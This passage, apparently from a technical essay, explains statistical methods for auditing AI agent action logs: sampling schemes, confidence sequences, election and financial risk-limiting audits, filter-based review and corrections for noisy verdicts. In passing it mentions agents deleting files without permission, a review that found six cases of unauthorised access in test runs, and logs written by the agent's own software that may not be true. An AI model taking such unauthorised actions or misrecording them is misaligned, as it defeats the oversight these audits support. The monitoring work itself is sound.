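The exact hypergeometric limit for the whole log does not carry over to stratified samples. Consider a log of four entries divided into two strata of two, with one violation in each stratum. Reading one entry drawn at random from each stratum finds no violation 1/4 of the time. The hypergeometric formula gives only 1/6, because it assumes that both entries are drawn uniformly from the whole log. The binomial formula gives exactly 1/4.

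Stratification also makes the estimate worse in this log, raising the variance of the count from 1/3 to 1/2. Klaassen and Lenstra (2008), in *Why stratification may hurt, & how much*, bound this effect. They write that statisticians discovered it more than sixty years earlier, and that it can occur even with the best possible allocation. It arises when the strata have similar violation rates. Dividing the log then gains nothing and weakens the tendency of one violation in the sample to make others less likely. With large strata the loss is tiny. For blocks of ten with at most one violation each, the variance of the count is 9.00, compared with 8.91 for a uniform sample of 1,000.

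If the sampling fractions differ between strata, the total count no longer estimates K/N. The auditor then needs the Horvitz–Thompson estimator or a separate limit for each stratum, as with the high-risk and low-risk groups. Separate limits become very loose with many strata, because each one gets a small part of the 5% allowance for error.

### Keeping each entry with a fixed probability

Logging software often saves space by keeping each entry independently with a fixed probability q, so the sample size is random. With q = 5% and 10,000 entries, the sample size averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 22.

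Under this scheme, once the sample size is known, all samples of that size are equally likely. If the software kept 512 entries, the auditor can treat them as 512 entries drawn uniformly without replacement. Every bound for uniform sampling then applies, including the exact hypergeometric limit.

That approach requires N, which may be unknown if the software doesn't count the entries it discards. In that case, the auditor can use the fact that each of the K violations is kept with probability q, so the number of violations in the sample is binomial with K trials and probability q. This swapped binomial calculation is exact here but was only an approximation for a uniform sample.

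Ignoring N adds little error to the estimate of K when violations are rare. It adds a lot when they are common, because the estimate then varies with the random sample size. If all 10,000 entries were violations, dividing the number kept by 5% would give an estimate with a standard deviation of 436, whereas an auditor who used N and saw only violations would estimate K at exactly 10,000.

The software's setting has to match this description. If the software keeps or discards whole sessions, the sessions are the units. If it keeps every error and 5% of everything else, errors have an inclusion probability of 1, and the auditor should treat them as a separate stratum.

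### Partial replacement and Pólya urns

Some schemes fall between uniform sampling with and without replacement, and others go beyond replacement. Almost no auditor would choose them, but they show what makes the bounds for independent draws hold or fail.

In a random replacement plan, the auditor puts the entry back after the kth draw with probability r_k and removes it otherwise. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1974 that raising these probabilities can never reduce the expected value of any function in a certain class. The class is described by van Zwet, in *An Inequality for Random Replacement Sampling Plans*. Its functions ignore the order of the draws and satisfy

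2φ(u, v, …) ≤ φ(u, u, …) + φ(v, v, …),

where u and v are any two entries and the dots stand for the rest of the sample. Convex functions of the sample total belong to it.

According to van Zwet, Karlin showed that sampling without replacement gives the lowest expected value among all these plans. Karlin also showed that when the log contains only two distinct values, such as zeros and ones, sampling with replacement gives the highest expected value for convex functions of a total. The relative-entropy bound therefore holds for violation counts under any random replacement plan. Van Zwet extends the comparison with full replacement to another class of functions.

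The ordering of plans in between is harder to prove. In *On Karlin's Conjecture for Random Replacement Sampling Plans*, Krafft and Schaefer (1984) proved the ordering for samples of up to five, and for larger samples if the population is large enough. They also found a counterexample to the converse, in which Karlin had conjectured that if one plan gives higher expected values than another for every function in the class, its replacement probabilities must be higher too.

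In a Pólya urn, an auditor returns each drawn entry along with extra copies of it, so drawing an entry makes it more likely to be drawn again. If the auditor adds one extra copy per draw in the log of four entries with one violation, two draws yield zero, one or two violations with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The expected count is still 0.5, but the expected square of the count is 0.7, compared with 0.625 for ordinary replacement and 0.5 without replacement.

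Luh and Pippenger proved that sampling without replacement is below every Pólya scheme in the convex order. They left open how two Pólya schemes compare, and Ben-Hamou and colleagues showed that the scheme that adds more copies is higher. Their coupling places two urns side by side and uses blank balls to fill the gaps in the urn with fewer copies. For counts of zeros and ones, Meleşteu, Pascu and Pascu (2022), in *Convex ordering of Pólya random variables and monotonicity of the error estimate*, prove that the count rises continuously in the convex order as the number of added copies increases, even when that number is fractional or negative. Removing the drawn entry corresponds to adding −1 copies. Their condition covers this case only if n − 1 is at most K and at most N − K, which excludes the running example.

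Bounds for independent draws fail for Pólya urns because the number of violations in the sample varies more than it would with independent draws. Suppose an auditor of the running example adds a million copies of each entry drawn. Nearly every later draw then repeats the first, and the sample contains no violations about 99% of the time, while the bound for 500 independent draws is 0.66%. A review tool that keeps suggesting entries similar to those already read could have a milder version of the same problem.

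### Schemes, valid bounds and conditions

The table covers fixed-size designs and independent inclusion for a yes-or-no rule. "Independent-draw bounds" means the Hoeffding, Bernstein and relative-entropy bounds.

| Scheme | Do independent-draw bounds hold? | Bound to use | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform without replacement | Yes | Exact hypergeometric limit | Known N |
| Risk-weighted with replacement | Yes, for the weighted estimate (Hoeffding and Bernstein) | Hoeffding or Bernstein | Known drawing probabilities, none zero |
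| Risk-weighted successive draws | Upper tail only, if no clean entry outweighs a violation | Sub-Gaussian bound around the expected count, with four times Hoeffding's margin | Positive weights; inclusion probabilities needed to estimate K |
| Pivotal method | Not in general | Foster and Hart's bounds, at most 1.5 times Hoeffding's margin | Inclusion probabilities chosen beforehand; consistent order |
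| Rejective sampling | Bounds for independent inclusion hold, up to a factor of 2 | Bounds from negative association | Known inclusion probabilities |
| Whole sessions | Yes for sessions, no for entries | Exact limit on sessions with violations | Uniform draw of sessions; known maximum length |
| Every tenth entry | No | None from a single starting point | Shuffle the log first to make the draw uniform |
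| Strata with equal sampling fractions | Yes | Binomial upper limit | Separate uniform draw in each stratum |
| Strata with unequal fractions | Only within each stratum | Exact limit for each stratum, added together | Error allowance divided among strata |
| Independent inclusion with fixed probability | Yes, given the sample size | Exact hypergeometric limit, or binomial with K trials | Known N, or known q |
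| Random replacement plan | Yes, for violation counts | Relative-entropy bound | Replacement probabilities fixed beforehand |
| Pólya urn with added copies | No | None of the bounds above | – |

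## Checking entries in sequence and stopping early

The limits so far assume that the auditor's verdicts don't affect the sample size. But an auditor reads entries one at a time and would like to stop once the result looks clear. Stopping this way with an ordinary 95% limit raises the chance of a false report well above 5%.

### How often early stopping misleads

Suppose the auditor in the running example hopes to report a violation rate below 1%. The true rate is exactly 1%, so this report would be false. The auditor recalculates the exact 95% upper limit on the number of violations after every entry and stops as soon as the limit falls below 100. The table shows when the auditor can stop within the first 1,000 entries.

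| Violations found | Entries read when the limit falls below 100 | Chance of first stopping there | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 294 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 464 | 2.6% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 615 | 1.8% | 9.4% |
| 3 | 755 | 1.4% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 890 | 1.2% | 12.0% |

An auditor who commits to any one of these sample sizes makes the false report at most 5% of the time. Checking the result at each size in turn raises that rate to 12.0%, because a result that isn't misleading at 294 entries can still be misleading at 464.

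Drawing with replacement doesn't help, since the same calculation with the binomial limit gives 11.8%. An auditor who draws with replacement and sets no maximum number of draws is certain to make the false report eventually.

### Confidence sequences and Ville's inequality

A 95% confidence sequence gives a set of possible values for K after each entry is read, and with probability at least 95%, every set contains the true K. The auditor may therefore stop at any point and for any reason.

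For yes-or-no verdicts, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build such a sequence from Bayes' rule. The auditor gives every possible K a positive starting weight π₀(K), with the weights adding up to 1. This is the working prior. After t verdicts, Bayes' rule turns it into a working posterior π_t(K). The method tracks the ratio

R_t(K) = π₀(K) / π_t(K),

which grows when the verdicts count against K.

Let L_t(K) be the probability of the verdicts so far if the log contains K violations, and let A_t be the average of L_t over all possible K, weighted by the prior. By Bayes' rule, π_t(K) = π₀(K)L_t(K)/A_t, so

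R_t(K) = A_t / L_t(K).

Now take the true K. The next verdict has probability L_(t+1)(K)/L_t(K), and it changes the ratio to A_(t+1)/L_(t+1)(K). Multiplying the two leaves A_(t+1)/L_t(K). The values of A_(t+1) for a clean entry and for a violation add up to A_t, so the expected next ratio is A_t/L_t(K), the current one. The ratio at the true K is therefore a martingale that starts at 1. (If the true K rules out one of the two verdicts, the expected ratio can fall, which only makes errors rarer.)

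By Ville's inequality, if a quantity starts at 1, never goes below zero and is not expected to rise, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, consider a gambler who starts with $1, plays only fair games and leaves on reaching $20. The gambler's expected final wealth is at most $1, so by Markov's inequality the gambler leaves with $20 at most 5% of the time.

The auditor therefore rejects every K whose ratio has reached 20. This rejects the true K in at most 5% of audits, however often the auditor checks the results. A rejected K can stay rejected, so an unlucky run of later entries never forces the auditor to loosen a limit.

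The guarantee holds for any working prior chosen before the reading starts, even a badly mistaken one, but the width depends on the prior. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest equal weights when the auditor has no idea what K is, which makes A_t equal to 1/(t + 1) after t clean entries. After 500 clean entries, the auditor can then reject only those K for which a clean sample has probability 1/10,020 or less.

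The table gives upper limits on K for a log of 10,000 entries after 500 have been checked. The second prior is a beta-binomial distribution, from the family that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use, with parameters 1 and 100 and a mean of about 99 violations.

| Method | No violations found | Five found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact limit for a fixed sample size | 58 | 206 |
| Sequence, prior favouring low K | 92 | 276 |
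| Sequence, equal weights | 177 | 371 |

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas say that an auditor loses "not much" by using a sequence instead of a fixed-size interval. Their comparison uses fixed-size Hoeffding-type intervals and a population of 1,000, half ones and half zeros. The loss is much larger here, where violations are rare and the fixed-size limit is exact. Part of the gap arises because the sequence also provides a lower limit. An auditor who expects few violations should write down a prior that reflects that.

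Identifying the majority is easier. In a single run, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas drew balls without replacement from an urn with 650 green and 350 red. After 61 draws, the 95% confidence sequences for the two colours no longer overlapped, so they could stop and declare a green majority. The same method needed 123 calls in their example of an imaginary opinion survey with the same split.

### Sequences for severity scores

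For scores between 0 and 1, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas apply Ville's inequality to a different process. It uses the same estimate of the mean as their fixed-size interval. Let W_t be the divisor in that estimate after t draws, which is N/N + N/(N − 1) + … + N/(N − t + 1). The auditor picks a positive number λ in advance, and the one-sided 95% margin after t draws is

(tλ²/8 + ln 20) / (λW_t).

Choosing λ = √(8 ln 20 / 500) makes the margin at 500 entries equal to the margin for a fixed sample of that size, so the option to stop early doesn't widen it. The margins at other sizes are wider than they could be. An auditor with no particular size in mind can let λ shrink as more entries are read.

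Their variance-adaptive sequence replaces λ²/8 for each entry with

(X_i − m_(i−1))² × (−ln(1 − λ) − λ),

where X_i is the new score and m_(i−1) is the estimate of the mean before that entry. A score close to the estimate adds almost nothing to the margin. In the plots Waudby-Smith and Ramdas present, this sequence is clearly narrower when the scores vary little, and the Hoeffding-type sequence has a slight edge when they vary a lot.

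Serfling already had a result of this kind in 1974. His maximal inequality, which Bardenet and Maillard restate, fixes a sample size n in advance and covers all smaller sizes as well. With the same probability as in his bound for n alone, the error of the sample mean stays below

ε × n(N − k) / (k(N − n))

at every size k up to n. At k = n this is ε, and it grows quickly for smaller k. A companion inequality by Bardenet and Maillard covers the sizes from n upwards, where the allowed error stays at ε and never shrinks. An auditor who wants both has to split the 5% between them.

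The table compares one-sided 95% margins in percentage points for N = 10,000. The Hoeffding-type sequence and the maximal inequalities use 500 as the planned size. The adaptive column uses λ = 1/2 and assumes that 1% of entries are violations, spread evenly.

| Entries read | Fixed size | Hoeffding-type sequence | Adaptive sequence | Maximal inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 6.3 | 30.8 |
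| 500 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 5.9 |
| 2,000 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 5.9 |

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also found in their comparison that the maximal inequalities are about as tight as their Hoeffding-type sequence near the planned size and looser everywhere else.

### Betting against a wrong result

Sequential tests on fixed records are most common in election audits. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw paper ballots at random and check them by hand until the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot. The risk limit, often 5%, is the largest chance that the audit will confirm the reported outcome if that outcome is wrong.

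*ALPHA* is one of the betting-based tests that let an auditor check entries in sequence and stop early. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) describes the version for ballots drawn without replacement. The test works as follows in a two-candidate race where every ballot counts for one of the candidates.

1. Start with a wealth of 1 and suppose that the race was a tie. Before each draw, let μ be the reported winner's share of the unread ballots under that assumption. In a race with 1,000 ballots, μ is 500/1,000 at first, and after ten draws with seven votes for the winner it is 493/990.

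2. Choose a guess η for the winner's actual share of the unread ballots, based on the reported result and the ballots already read.

3. Multiply the wealth by η/μ if the next ballot is for the winner and by (1 − η)/(1 − μ) if it is for the loser. If the race was a tie, the expected factor is μ × η/μ + (1 − μ) × (1 − η)/(1 − μ) = 1, so the wealth is a martingale. If the reported winner actually lost, wealth tends to shrink.

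4. Stop and confirm the outcome when the wealth reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, this happens in at most 5% of audits of a wrong outcome.

The guess affects only the speed of the audit. With a reported share of 65%, a vote for the winner multiplies the wealth by about 1.3 and a vote for the loser by about 0.7. If the report is right, the wealth reaches 20 after about 66 ballots on average.

The number of ballots this test has to check depends mainly on the margin and hardly at all on the number cast. In November 2026 Texas began its first risk-limiting audit, of a Senate race with about ten million ballots and a margin of nearly 1.2 million, according to Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026). For a 56 to 44 split like this one, the test would need about 415 randomly drawn ballots on average, compared with about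 15,000 for a 51 to 49 split.

The same test works for an AI log. Suppose the auditor wants to show that fewer than 2% of 10,000 entries are violations and bets against K = 200 violations with η = 0.01. Each clean entry raises the wealth by about 1%, and 287 clean entries in a row are enough to stop. Each violation cuts the wealth roughly in half, and recovering that loss takes about 70 more clean entries. If K is actually 100, the audit takes about 900 entries on average.

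A fixed sample of 600 entries can support the same claim only if it contains six or fewer violations, which happens about 61% of the time. Otherwise, the auditor can't read further to support the claim, because doing so would break the guarantee. A sequential auditor reads more entries on average but can always continue.

Some audits use a Bayesian stopping rule instead. The auditor chooses a prior, calculates the posterior probability that the reported winner really lost, and stops when it is low enough. *A Unified Evaluation of Two-Candidate Ballot-Polling Election Auditing Methods* (2020) proves that such audits can respect a 5% risk limit, whether they sample with or without replacement, but the cutoff for the posterior typically has to be below 5%. The auditor must calculate the cutoff separately for each combination of prior and sampling scheme.

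### What election officials do in practice

Election officials finalize the list of ballots before they draw a sample. In Pennsylvania's 2024 audit, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*, counties first uploaded ballot manifests, which list how many ballots they have and how they store them. State employees then rolled dice on a livestream to produce a 20-digit number, which open-source software used to select the ballots. Because the manifests were uploaded before the dice were rolled, nobody preparing one could know which ballots would be selected.

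As another safeguard, a Georgia official posted a hash of the file containing all machine tallies when the state's audit of the June 2026 runoff began. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The Citizen's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026) explains how to check the published file against the posted hash.

Pennsylvania and Georgia both draw whole batches of ballots and compare a hand count of each batch with the machine count. Each batch is one unit of the sample, as a whole session could be in an AI log. Pennsylvania's 2024 audit covered 55 batches in 32 counties and found seven vote discrepancies. A Georgia audit in July 2025 had a risk limit of 5%, and 280 of its 282 batches matched exactly, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *Georgia’s 2025 PSC runoff RLA confirms accurate vote count* (2025).

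Boulder County, Colorado, checks single ballots, which is closer to sampling log entries. Its *Official Results for 2026 Statewide Primary Election Posted following successful Risk-Limiting Audit* (2026) reports that teams from both parties compared 289 of the 100,423 ballots received with the voting system's record of each one and found no discrepancies. If we treat the 289 as a uniform sample of fixed size, the 95% upper limit is about 1,030 wrongly recorded ballots, or 1%. That limit is reassuring in a race with a wide margin, but it does not show that errors are extremely rare.

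The risk-limiting audit of Georgia's June 2026 runoff checked a sample of 401 batches and found over 99.99% agreement. CBS News' *Georgia ballot audit finds 23 discrepancies* reports that officials also audited images of all 1,111,856 ballots and found 23 discrepancies, all on ballots marked by hand. A uniform sample of 500 ballots would have had about a 1% chance of including any of the 23. The risk-limiting audit was meant to check who won, and it gave good evidence of that. But someone auditing an AI's log for a handful of disastrous actions could easily miss them all in a sample, and stopping early makes that more likely.

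Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues (2018), in *Bernoulli Ballot Polling*, propose including each ballot independently with a fixed probability, as some logging software does with entries. Polling places could also then start the audit on election night, without a central list of ballots. They calculate that an audit with a 1% sampling rate and a 5% risk limit would have confirmed the 2016 presidential result in 42 states with a probability of at least 99%, if the reported margins were correct. They acknowledge that the method may require examining more ballots than others do.

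### Financial audits with help from a predictive model

Ballots all count equally, but a million-dollar invoice matters more than a ten-dollar one. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, by Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, extends the betting approach to this case. Each transaction has a reported value and an unknown misstated fraction between 0 and 1. The auditor wants to estimate the misstated share of the total reported value to within a chosen accuracy, such as five percentage points, with a 5% risk of error.

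Before each draw, the auditor may give the unread transactions any positive probabilities, even ones that depend on what earlier checks found. When transaction i comes up, the auditor calculates

Z = (its share of total value × its misstated fraction) / (its probability on this draw).

The expected value of Z is the misstated share still unread. For each candidate answer m, the auditor keeps a betting wealth and multiplies it at each draw by 1 + λ(Z − μ), where μ is the misstated share that would remain unread if m were right. The auditor rules out any m whose wealth reaches 20. This method needs only the probability of each draw given the earlier ones, so the auditor doesn't have to compute the inclusion probabilities of successive sampling, which is difficult.

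Shekhar and colleagues compare several ways to set each entry's probability of being drawn. Drawing in proportion to the misstated amount would be ideal, since it makes Z constant, but the auditor would have to know the misstated amounts already. Drawing in proportion to reported value doesn't require knowing them and keeps Z between 0 and 1. If a model predicts the misstated fractions, the auditor can draw in proportion to reported value times predicted fraction, provided every prediction is within a known relative error of the true fraction.

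Without that assurance, the auditor can use the predictions as a control variate. The model has scored every transaction, so the auditor knows the expected score of the next draw exactly. The difference between the actual and expected scores averages zero, so adding a multiple of it to Z leaves Z's expected value unchanged. If scores and misstatements are correlated, a suitable multiple cancels part of the random variation. The auditor estimates this multiple from earlier draws, and it shrinks towards zero if the scores don't help predict misstatements. The 5% guarantee holds whether or not the scores are useful.

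Shekhar and colleagues ran all their experiments as simulations. They generated a mix of large and small transactions, with the large ones on average between 10 and 1,000 times the small ones. They concentrated the misstatements in either the large transactions or the small ones, and ran 500 trials with 5% accuracy and 5% risk. Uniform sampling with the betting sequence alone stopped only after covering every transaction. Sampling by value stopped earlier, and earlier still when the auditor also used the fact that unread transactions can't be misstated by more than their total value.

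Predictions within 10% of the true misstated fractions further reduced the amount of reading. Control variates did too, in a test with 200 transactions and scores made of 90% truth and 10% random noise. The reduction grew as the scores became more accurate, and there was little or none with poor scores.

These savings were measured on invented ledgers with invented model errors, and only part of them would carry over to AI logs. If every entry counts equally, drawing by value is the same as uniform sampling. Drawing by prediction is hardly usable for yes-or-no rules, because a clean entry has a true value of zero and the only score within 10% of zero is zero itself. The model would have to clear every clean entry with certainty, which would make the audit unnecessary.

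Control variates still work, but the gain depends on the correlation between scores and violations, which tends to be modest when violations are rare. Suppose a model flags 200 of the 10,000 entries in the running example and catches 80 of the 100 violations. The correlation between flags and violations is only 0.56, so the best control variate reduces the variance by about 31%.

### From ballots and invoices to AI logs

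The sequential mathematics of election audits applies fully here, since a log of zeros and ones is no different from a pile of ballots for two candidates. The order of work also carries over and takes few resources. An auditor can close the log, publish a hash of it, write down the rule and the test, and only then roll dice for the seed.

An equivalent of the paper record is harder to find for AI logs. In a ballot comparison, auditors check the machine's tally against the paper, which is separate evidence. An AI log is often the only account of what the agent did, and the agent's own software may have produced it. An auditor who reads an entry carefully can tell whether the recorded action broke the rule, but not whether the record is true. Independent records, such as a file server's own history or a bank's list of payments, could serve the same purpose as the paper where they exist.

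Election officials also check that the set of ballots is complete. Boulder County reconciles the number of votes with the number of ballots, and the number of ballots with the number of eligible voters. To check a log the same way, an AI auditor needs a count of actions from outside the log.

Ballots are mostly easy to judge, but the Pennsylvania report still attributes discrepancies to hand-counting mistakes and to stray or unclear marks that require a subjective decision. Log entries can be harder. Whether an agent had permission to delete a file can depend on an instruction 40 steps earlier, and two careful readers may disagree. If readers settle doubtful cases after seeing how close the wealth is to 20, their verdicts can bring back the early-stopping problem, so they should judge each entry without knowing the running result.

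Election audits and AI log audits also differ in what happens when the evidence never becomes strong enough. Election officials can count all the ballots by hand, and the risk limit's guarantee depends on their willingness to do so. An auditor can rarely read every entry in a log of ten million. An auditor who runs out of time can still report the current upper limit from the confidence sequence, which is valid at any stopping point, but must report it even if it is far higher than hoped.

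## Field studies of logs filtered or labelled by a model

In audits of very large logs, a filter usually marks suspicious entries, people or a language model judge those, and the rest go unread. Auditors rarely choose entries at random. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe this arrangement in legal disclosure, where a search or classifier picks the documents that reviewers see, and in the screening of studies for systematic reviews.

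Suppose a filter marks 200 of the 10,000 entries in the running example and catches 80 of the 100 violations. Reviewers who read all 200 learn that 40% of the marks were right. The other 20 violations are among the 9,800 unmarked entries, but the reviewers can't tell from the marked entries whether the unmarked ones contain zero violations, 20 or 2,000.

### Marked entries cannot bound the misses

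Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that reading marked entries, however many, cannot show how many violations were left unmarked. They compare the real log with an imaginary one that has the same marks and the same verdicts on marked entries, but in which every unmarked entry is a violation. An auditor who reads only marked entries sees the same thing in both logs and has to report the same upper limit on misses. All 9,800 unmarked entries in the imaginary log are misses, so the auditor has to report a limit of 9,800 for the real log too.

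The imaginary log is far-fetched, and an auditor may have good reasons to trust the filter, but those reasons must come from evidence other than the marked entries, such as an earlier test.

The auditor can fix this by sampling the unmarked entries. If the auditor reads 500 of the 9,800, drawn uniformly without replacement, the sample contains no violations about 35% of the time. In that case, the exact hypergeometric upper limit is 57 missed violations, or 137 violations in the whole log after adding the 80 already found. Finding one missed violation is slightly more likely (38%) and raises the two limits to 90 and 170. By comparison, when a uniform sample of 500 entries from the whole log contained five violations, the limit was 206, but the auditor read 200 fewer entries.

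The filter must be final before anyone looks at this sample. If the auditor finds a miss and adjusts the filter to catch it, the same sample no longer supports a limit for the new filter. According to Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, even knowing only whether the filter passed or failed makes the sample invalid for a redesigned filter. For the next round, the auditor needs fresh entries or a sequential method chosen before the first round.

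### How many unmarked entries an audit must read

Let N₀ be the number of unmarked entries, and suppose the auditor wants to rule out m or more missed violations. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari ask how little reading could possibly be enough. They allow the auditor to read every marked entry, to choose each unmarked entry in the light of earlier verdicts, and to stop at any time. They make two demands:

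- If there are m or more misses, the audit wrongly reports "fewer than m" with probability at most δ.
- If there are no misses, it reports "fewer than m" with probability at least 1 − β.

Any such audit must, on average, read at least

(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

unmarked entries when there are no misses. The proof goes as follows.

1. Run the audit on a log with no misses, and let T be the number of unmarked entries it covers.

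2. Now turn m unmarked entries, chosen at random, into violations. Each entry that the auditor read has a chance of m/N₀ of being one of them, so the chance that the auditor read any of them is at most mT/N₀.

3. If the auditor read none of them, every verdict is the same as before. The auditor therefore takes the same steps and makes the same report.

4. The chance of a false "fewer than m" is thus at least 1 − β minus the average of mT/N₀. It may not exceed δ, and rearranging gives the bound.

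Adapting to earlier verdicts doesn't help because, in a log with no misses, every unmarked entry is clean, so there is nothing to adapt to. The filter's scores don't help either, because the guarantee has to hold even for logs in which the missed violations have the lowest scores.

At 95% confidence, the size of a plain uniform sample is within about a factor of three of this minimum. If the auditor reads N₀(1 − δ^(1/m)) unmarked entries, which is at most (N₀/m) × ln(1/δ), and finds no violations, the auditor can validly report "fewer than m". The table sets β = 0 because a uniform sample always passes a log with no misses.

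| Unmarked entries | Misses to rule out | Minimum for any audit, on average | Uniform sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,800 | 100 or more | 93 | 290 |
| 9,800 | 20 or more | 466 | 1,364 |
| 141,000 | 6 or more | 22,325 | 55,419 |

The last row describes a log about the size of Anthropic's review of test runs, which identified six cases of unauthorised access. Ruling out six further cases among that many unmarked runs would require reading more than 20,000 of them, however they were chosen.

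Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's example uses a collection of 100,000 sentences. The filter selects 30,000 and leaves 70,000. An auditor reads 300 of the 70,000 and finds nothing relevant. With 2.5% allowed for error, the exact limit is 853 missed sentences. One relevant sentence in the sample would raise the limit to 1,287, and two would raise it to 1,668.

The auditor can also estimate the filter's recall, the share of all relevant sentences that it selected. A second sample of 500 selected sentences contains 100 relevant ones, which gives a lower limit of 4,983 relevant sentences among the 30,000 selected. With at most 853 relevant sentences missed, recall is at least 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or about 85%, with 95% confidence for the two limits together. The auditor needs both limits because even a small number of misses can be a large share of the relevant sentences. If 1% of a collection's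 sentences are relevant and the filter missed relevant sentences amounting to at most 0.5% of the collection, it may have missed half of the relevant sentences.

Sampling the whole collection instead would take 431 sentences to match the 300. The difference is modest because the filter left 70% of the collection unselected. If it had left only 20%, sampling the whole collection would take five times as many sentences as sampling the unselected part.

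The paper's motivating examples are filters for documents and for passages that a language model retrieves before answering a question. The proofs do not depend on the data being text, so they also apply to a fixed log of actions, although the assumption that verdicts are correct is harder to justify there.

### Prevalence of prohibited content at Pinterest

A filter can also guide a random sample without fully determining what people read. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for more than a year. The system estimates the share of a day's views that went to posts breaking a given policy, so each post counts in proportion to its views.

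The population is every post with at least one view that day, which can mean tens of millions of posts. Pinterest's safety models give each post a risk score s. With C for the number of views, the post's sampling weight is

w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε).

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly views and risk influence the draw. The small positive number ε keeps every weight above zero, so a low score makes a post unlikely to enter the sample but doesn't exclude it. Posts without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median.

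To draw m posts from the stream, the software gives each post a random number U between 0 and 1, computes −ln(U)/w, where w is the post's weight, and keeps the m posts with the smallest values. This is successive sampling without replacement, whose inclusion probabilities are hard to calculate exactly. Dobi and colleagues save the cut-off τ, the largest value among the posts kept, and approximate a post's inclusion probability by 1 − exp(−wτ).

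Their main estimator is simpler and comes from sampling with replacement. Let p be a post's weight divided by the sum of all weights. The estimate is

(sum of C/p over the violating posts in the sample) / (sum of C/p over all posts in the sample).

With ν = γ = 1, the views cancel and each sampled post is weighted roughly in proportion to 1/s. A violating post with a risk score of 0.01 counts 90 times as much as one with a score of 0.9. A single violating post with a low score can therefore move the day's estimate noticeably, and Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that a few heavily weighted posts can have a disproportionate effect when violations are very rare.

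They offer a variant of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator for draws without replacement, which uses approximate inclusion probabilities. They report that the two versions give similar results in large populations. The published 95% intervals are the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, a normal approximation that does not guarantee 95% coverage at any particular sample size.

Pinterest labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day in the three policy areas the paper describes. Using risk scores made the share of violating posts in the sample 6.0 to 11.4 times what it was when sampling by views alone. Dobi and colleagues estimate that the system can typically detect changes in weekly prevalence of 5.0% to 6.5% of its mean. They treat this as a best case because it assumes that errors on different days are independent.

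More violations in the sample do not guarantee a better estimate. In the running example, a sample of 400 high-risk and 100 low-risk entries contained over six times as many violations as a uniform sample, but its estimate was no more precise. Pinterest keeps its absolute prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders can't check how much narrower the production intervals became.

The paper's simulation used 300,000 invented posts, of which 0.5% broke the policy, and risk scores that separated violating from non-violating posts fairly well. Sampling by views and score gave clearly narrower intervals than sampling by views alone. The stated score distributions imply that the sample should contain about four times as many violations and that the interval should be about half as wide. The simulation drew posts with replacement, so it doesn't test the approximation that the production system needs.

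A language model then judges every sampled post, using its images, its text and a description of the policy. Before Pinterest launches a measurement, the model must reach a minimum quality on posts labelled by policy experts. Afterwards, people check a random part of each day's sample, and the team periodically retests the model on fresh expert labels. On these expert-labelled sets, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5% of theirs.

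Those figures don't show how often the model misses a violation or wrongly marks a clean post, and the paper doesn't give the two rates separately. These errors matter because, according to Dobi and colleagues, day-to-day variation in many policy areas comes more from the quality of the verdicts and changes in the mix of topics than from sampling error. The 95% intervals cover only the sampling error.

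### What wrong verdicts do to a count

Suppose a reviewer of the running example misses 20% of violations and wrongly marks 1% of clean entries as violations. Over the whole log, they would mark 80 of the 100 violations and 99 of the 9,900 clean entries, 179 in total. The false marks outnumber the correct ones because the log has 99 clean entries for every violation.

A sample of 500 entries then yields about nine marks. An auditor who treats these as nine violations gets an exact upper limit of 308. This is a valid limit on the number of entries the reviewer would mark, which is 179, but the sampling calculation doesn't guarantee that it also holds for the number of real violations, which is 100. The table shows the two sources of error in the estimated number of violations, assuming each entry would always get the same verdict.

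| Entries read | Standard deviation from sampling | Average error from wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 58 | 79 |
| 2,500 | 23 | 79 |
| 5,000 | 13 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 79 |

Reading more entries reduces only the sampling error. An auditor who reads the whole log has no sampling error but still reports 179 violations. In this example the count is too high, which errs on the side of caution, but without the false marks it would be too low.

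The standard correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to language models that act as judges. Let r be the share of violations that the reviewer marks, f the share of clean entries that the reviewer marks, and θ the true violation rate. The share of all entries with a mark is then

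q = rθ + f(1 − θ),

and solving for θ gives

θ = (q − f) / (r − f).

With q = 1.79%, r = 80% and f = 1%, the result is 0.79%/79%, which is exactly 1%.

The correction removes the average error but makes the estimate more variable. With 500 entries read, the standard deviation rises from 58 to 73, compared with 43 for a reviewer who makes no mistakes. About 11% of these samples contain five marks or fewer, which makes the corrected estimate zero or negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a model to judge whether pairs of points from different reviews of scientific papers are similar, sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for an estimate, but it would be a mistake to treat the zero as evidence that the log is clean.

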